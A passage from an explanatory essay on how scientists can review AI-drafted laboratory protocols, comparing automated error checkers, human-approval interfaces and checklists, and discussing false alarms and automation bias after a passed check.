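(0.20 × 0.752) / (0.20 × 0.752 + 0.80 × 0.428) = 0.150 / 0.493 ≈ 0.305

or about 31%. In 1,000 drafts, it would give about 150 correct warnings and 342 false ones.

| Share of drafts that are defective | GPT-6-luna's warnings that are right | BioPRM's warnings that are right |
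|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 89% |
| 20% | 31% | 68% |
| 5% | 8% | 31% |

BioPRM is far more useful at every level because its false-alarm rate is much lower. But if models improve until only one draft in 20 is defective, more than two thirds of its warnings will also be wrong.

The decimals in GPT-6-luna's rates overstate their precision. Shao and colleagues report testing every model on the same 2,649 protocols, but GPT-6-luna's published percentages exactly fit a sample of 265 protocols, 113 of them defective. If that was the sample, each rate could be off by about eight percentage points.

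Some of the false alarms may also be objections a laboratory would welcome. Under the test's rules, an unspecified time or temperature isn't an error by itself, so a model that objected to "mix well" could lose points. The team also accepted many of the reference protocols as sound because an existing dataset labelled them so, without a new manual review, and a careful reader might find real faults in some.

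BioPRM caught only 49% of state errors, such as a wash that follows a missing quenching step. The model learned from constructed errors like those in the test, and Shao and colleagues list longer protocols and natural errors as future work. They recommend using the tool to support expert review, not to replace it.

A laboratory could have people read only the drafts that a check flags. If 20% of 1,000 drafts were defective, GPT-6-luna would flag about 490 drafts and miss about 50 defective ones, while BioPRM would flag about 234 and miss 41. About 10% of the drafts that passed GPT-6-luna's check would therefore be defective, compared with about 5% of those that passed BioPRM's. That may be good enough for a cheap experiment, but it would be reckless for a dangerous one, particularly as neither check was designed to find hazards.

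### Combining checks with human approval

The EOS laboratory agent shows the scientist a diagram of the protocol, with a box for each task and arrows showing which depend on others. A program first checks that the devices exist, that no task depends on itself through a loop, and that values have the right units and fall within permitted ranges. It returns all the errors together so that the model can correct them. The scientist can edit the diagram directly or describe the changes they want, and must approve any action that would change something, such as starting a run.

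Angelopoulos and colleagues report that 63 of 65 protocols for mixing colours in a simulated laboratory needed no correction. One of the two that failed mixed colours without first fetching a beaker. A person looking at the diagram could notice that the first step was missing, but they would have to think of that step themselves.

Other errors would be harder to see in a diagram, which shows what the protocol contains but not what it leaves out. In a plan to improve the crystallisation of a drug compound, the agent aimed only to maximise yield, whereas the laboratory's own version also aimed for purity and the removal of impurities. In another task, the agent assumed that a balance didn't need zeroing. Angelopoulos and colleagues call such protocols "structurally valid but semantically imprecise".

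The agent can also ask the scientist up to ten questions. When the team tried this on the crystallisation plan, the agent asked about the goals before writing anything. A question is probably better than a check for this kind of gap, because the scientist has to give an answer and doesn't have to notice that something is missing. But the agent decides when to ask, so it may still make assumptions without raising them.

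EOS also reduced the minimum number of clicks and keystrokes for the crystallisation protocol from about 3,800 to 140. This saves a lot of effort but may weaken review. Typing every temperature gives someone a chance to think about each one, which they could miss by approving a finished diagram without opening its boxes. Angelopoulos and colleagues leave a formal study with scientists to future work.

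BioMARS 2.0, the cell-culture system, makes a plan from published methods, writes the protocol from the plan and then compares the two using fixed rules. This comparison detects missing, repeated or reordered steps, mismatched numbers and faulty citations. The system also gives the reviewer links from each step to the sentences it came from, and a person has to approve the protocol before laboratory use.

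The links should make wrong values quicker to check, since the reviewer doesn't have to search for the source. They help less with omissions, because a missing step has no link. The rules can also miss omissions. They compare the protocol with the plan, so if the plan never included a control, a protocol without one passes. To find such omissions, a reviewer would have to read the source from the beginning and look for what the plan left out.

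The expert-confirmed scores for BioMARS 2.0 and the success rate for EOS measure the quality of the software's protocols. Neither result shows that reviewers who use these aids catch more of the remaining defects.

### Whether people notice more with a list

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) tested an aid on people in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*. They studied machine-written answers to questions about scientific papers, not protocols. With experienced scientists, they sorted the faults in 68 answers into 20 patterns in seven categories, including incorrect answers, incomplete answers and invented content.

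Ten other scientists, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, then each chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions about them. A system built on Mixtral, a fairly small and now old model, answered the questions. In a two-hour session, each scientist first criticised the answers freely and then went through a list of questions based on the error patterns. For some of the faults, the table shows how many scientists reported them at each stage.

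| Fault | Reading freely | Using the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Right in outline, wrong in detail | 8 | 2 |
| Left out important references | 2 | 3 |
| Ignored a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

Without the list, the scientists noticed when an answer had misunderstood their work, but only one noticed invented citation details, and only because the system had got the scientist's own name wrong. With the list, eight reported such faults, although the discussion of the results names only five of them. The scientists knew the papers as well as anyone could, so expertise alone evidently didn't make them check the references.

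The study had no control group, and everyone used the list second, so some of the gain may have come from looking at the answers again. However, at least twice as many scientists reported invented citation details at the second stage as reported any other fault. A second look alone would probably have spread the gains more evenly, which suggests that the list itself helped. The study counted how many scientists reported each kind of fault and didn't plant errors, so it can't provide a detection rate or show whether the list also caused false alarms.

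Scientists reading freely found faults that the checklist didn't cover. Two spotted invented equations, three spotted false technical details and three spotted errors in general scientific knowledge. These faults hadn't come up when the team developed the checklist, so a reviewer who only answered its questions might have missed them. Reading a protocol freely first therefore seems better than starting with a checklist, although the study didn't compare the two orders.

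A checklist's content also depends on who writes it. While developing the categories, Martin-Boyle and colleagues had domain experts and a model developer label the same faulty answers. Of the 49 labels they produced, 20 were common to both, 15 came only from the experts and 14 came only from the developer. The experts cared more about scholarly quality and consistency, and the developer cared more about how well the system extracted information. A protocol checklist written only by a software team would probably cover units and file formats thoroughly but controls less well.

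The study of security requirements inspections gives stronger evidence for checklists because it included a comparison group. Both studies suggest that a checklist helps most with faults that readers could recognise but don't think to look for. For example, "Is there a blank, and does it contain the sample buffer?" is likely to help a biochemist who knows why the question matters, whereas "Are the controls adequate?" leaves the reader to work out what to check.

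Long checklists take up review time. At 30 seconds per item, the 17-element reporting checklist for protocols would take eight and a half minutes, more than a quarter of a half-hour review. Five of its elements concern the title, author and similar details, which software can check. The reviewer's copy could leave out those five, so that the reviewer has more time for the few controls and hazards whose omission would do the most damage.

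### After a passed check

A passed check can also lead to automation bias and make reviewers less careful with the rest of the draft. Detection software led to automation bias among readers of medical images.

Whether a check still helps depends on how many defects it can find. The following example uses invented figures. Each defective draft has one defect, and a reviewer working alone finds 40% of these defects. Software finds 75% of the defects that a program can check for, such as incorrect volumes and undefined materials, but none of the others, and the reviewer acts on every correct warning. The table compares a reviewer who stays just as careful when a draft passes the check with one who relaxes and finds only 10% of the remaining defects.

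| Share of defects that a program can check | Found, if the reviewer stays careful | Found, if the reviewer relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 51% | 27% |
| 50% | 63% | 44% |
| 75% | 74% | 61% |

The careful reviewer always does better with the software, but the relaxed reviewer does worse than the original 40% when a program can check fewer than about 44% of the defects. With the relaxed reviewer, the laboratory catches most arithmetic mistakes but misses nine in ten unsuitable controls, so its experiments may run more smoothly while more of them give misleading answers.

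The wording of a check's result could affect how reviewers interpret it. LabCompiler calls a protocol "verified" once it has passed the software's screening. Li and colleagues explain that this is an internal status and not proof of scientific correctness, but a busy reviewer may notice only the word. In a later stage of their study, 63.3% of the tasks meant for machines produced code that passed the device checks, yet the programs scored only 53.8 out of 100 for carrying out the intended experiment. A message such as "Volumes and materials agree; nobody has checked the controls or the wavelength" would be more useful than "verified".

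A trial could test whether reviewers miss more errors when they know a protocol has passed automatic checks. Researchers would plant unsuitable controls, which the software can't detect, in a set of protocols and truthfully tell half of the reviewers that the checks had passed. If those reviewers found fewer of the bad controls than the others did, the message would be the cause. The trial could also give some reviewers the protocol in prose and others the same content in fixed fields, and record false alarms and reading time as well as detection.

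Until a laboratory has results of that kind, it could have software correct calculations such as the dye volume and mark the changes before anyone reads the draft, because a reviewer gains little by repeating the multiplication. It could withhold any automatic overall score or approval until the reviewer has written down their own objections.
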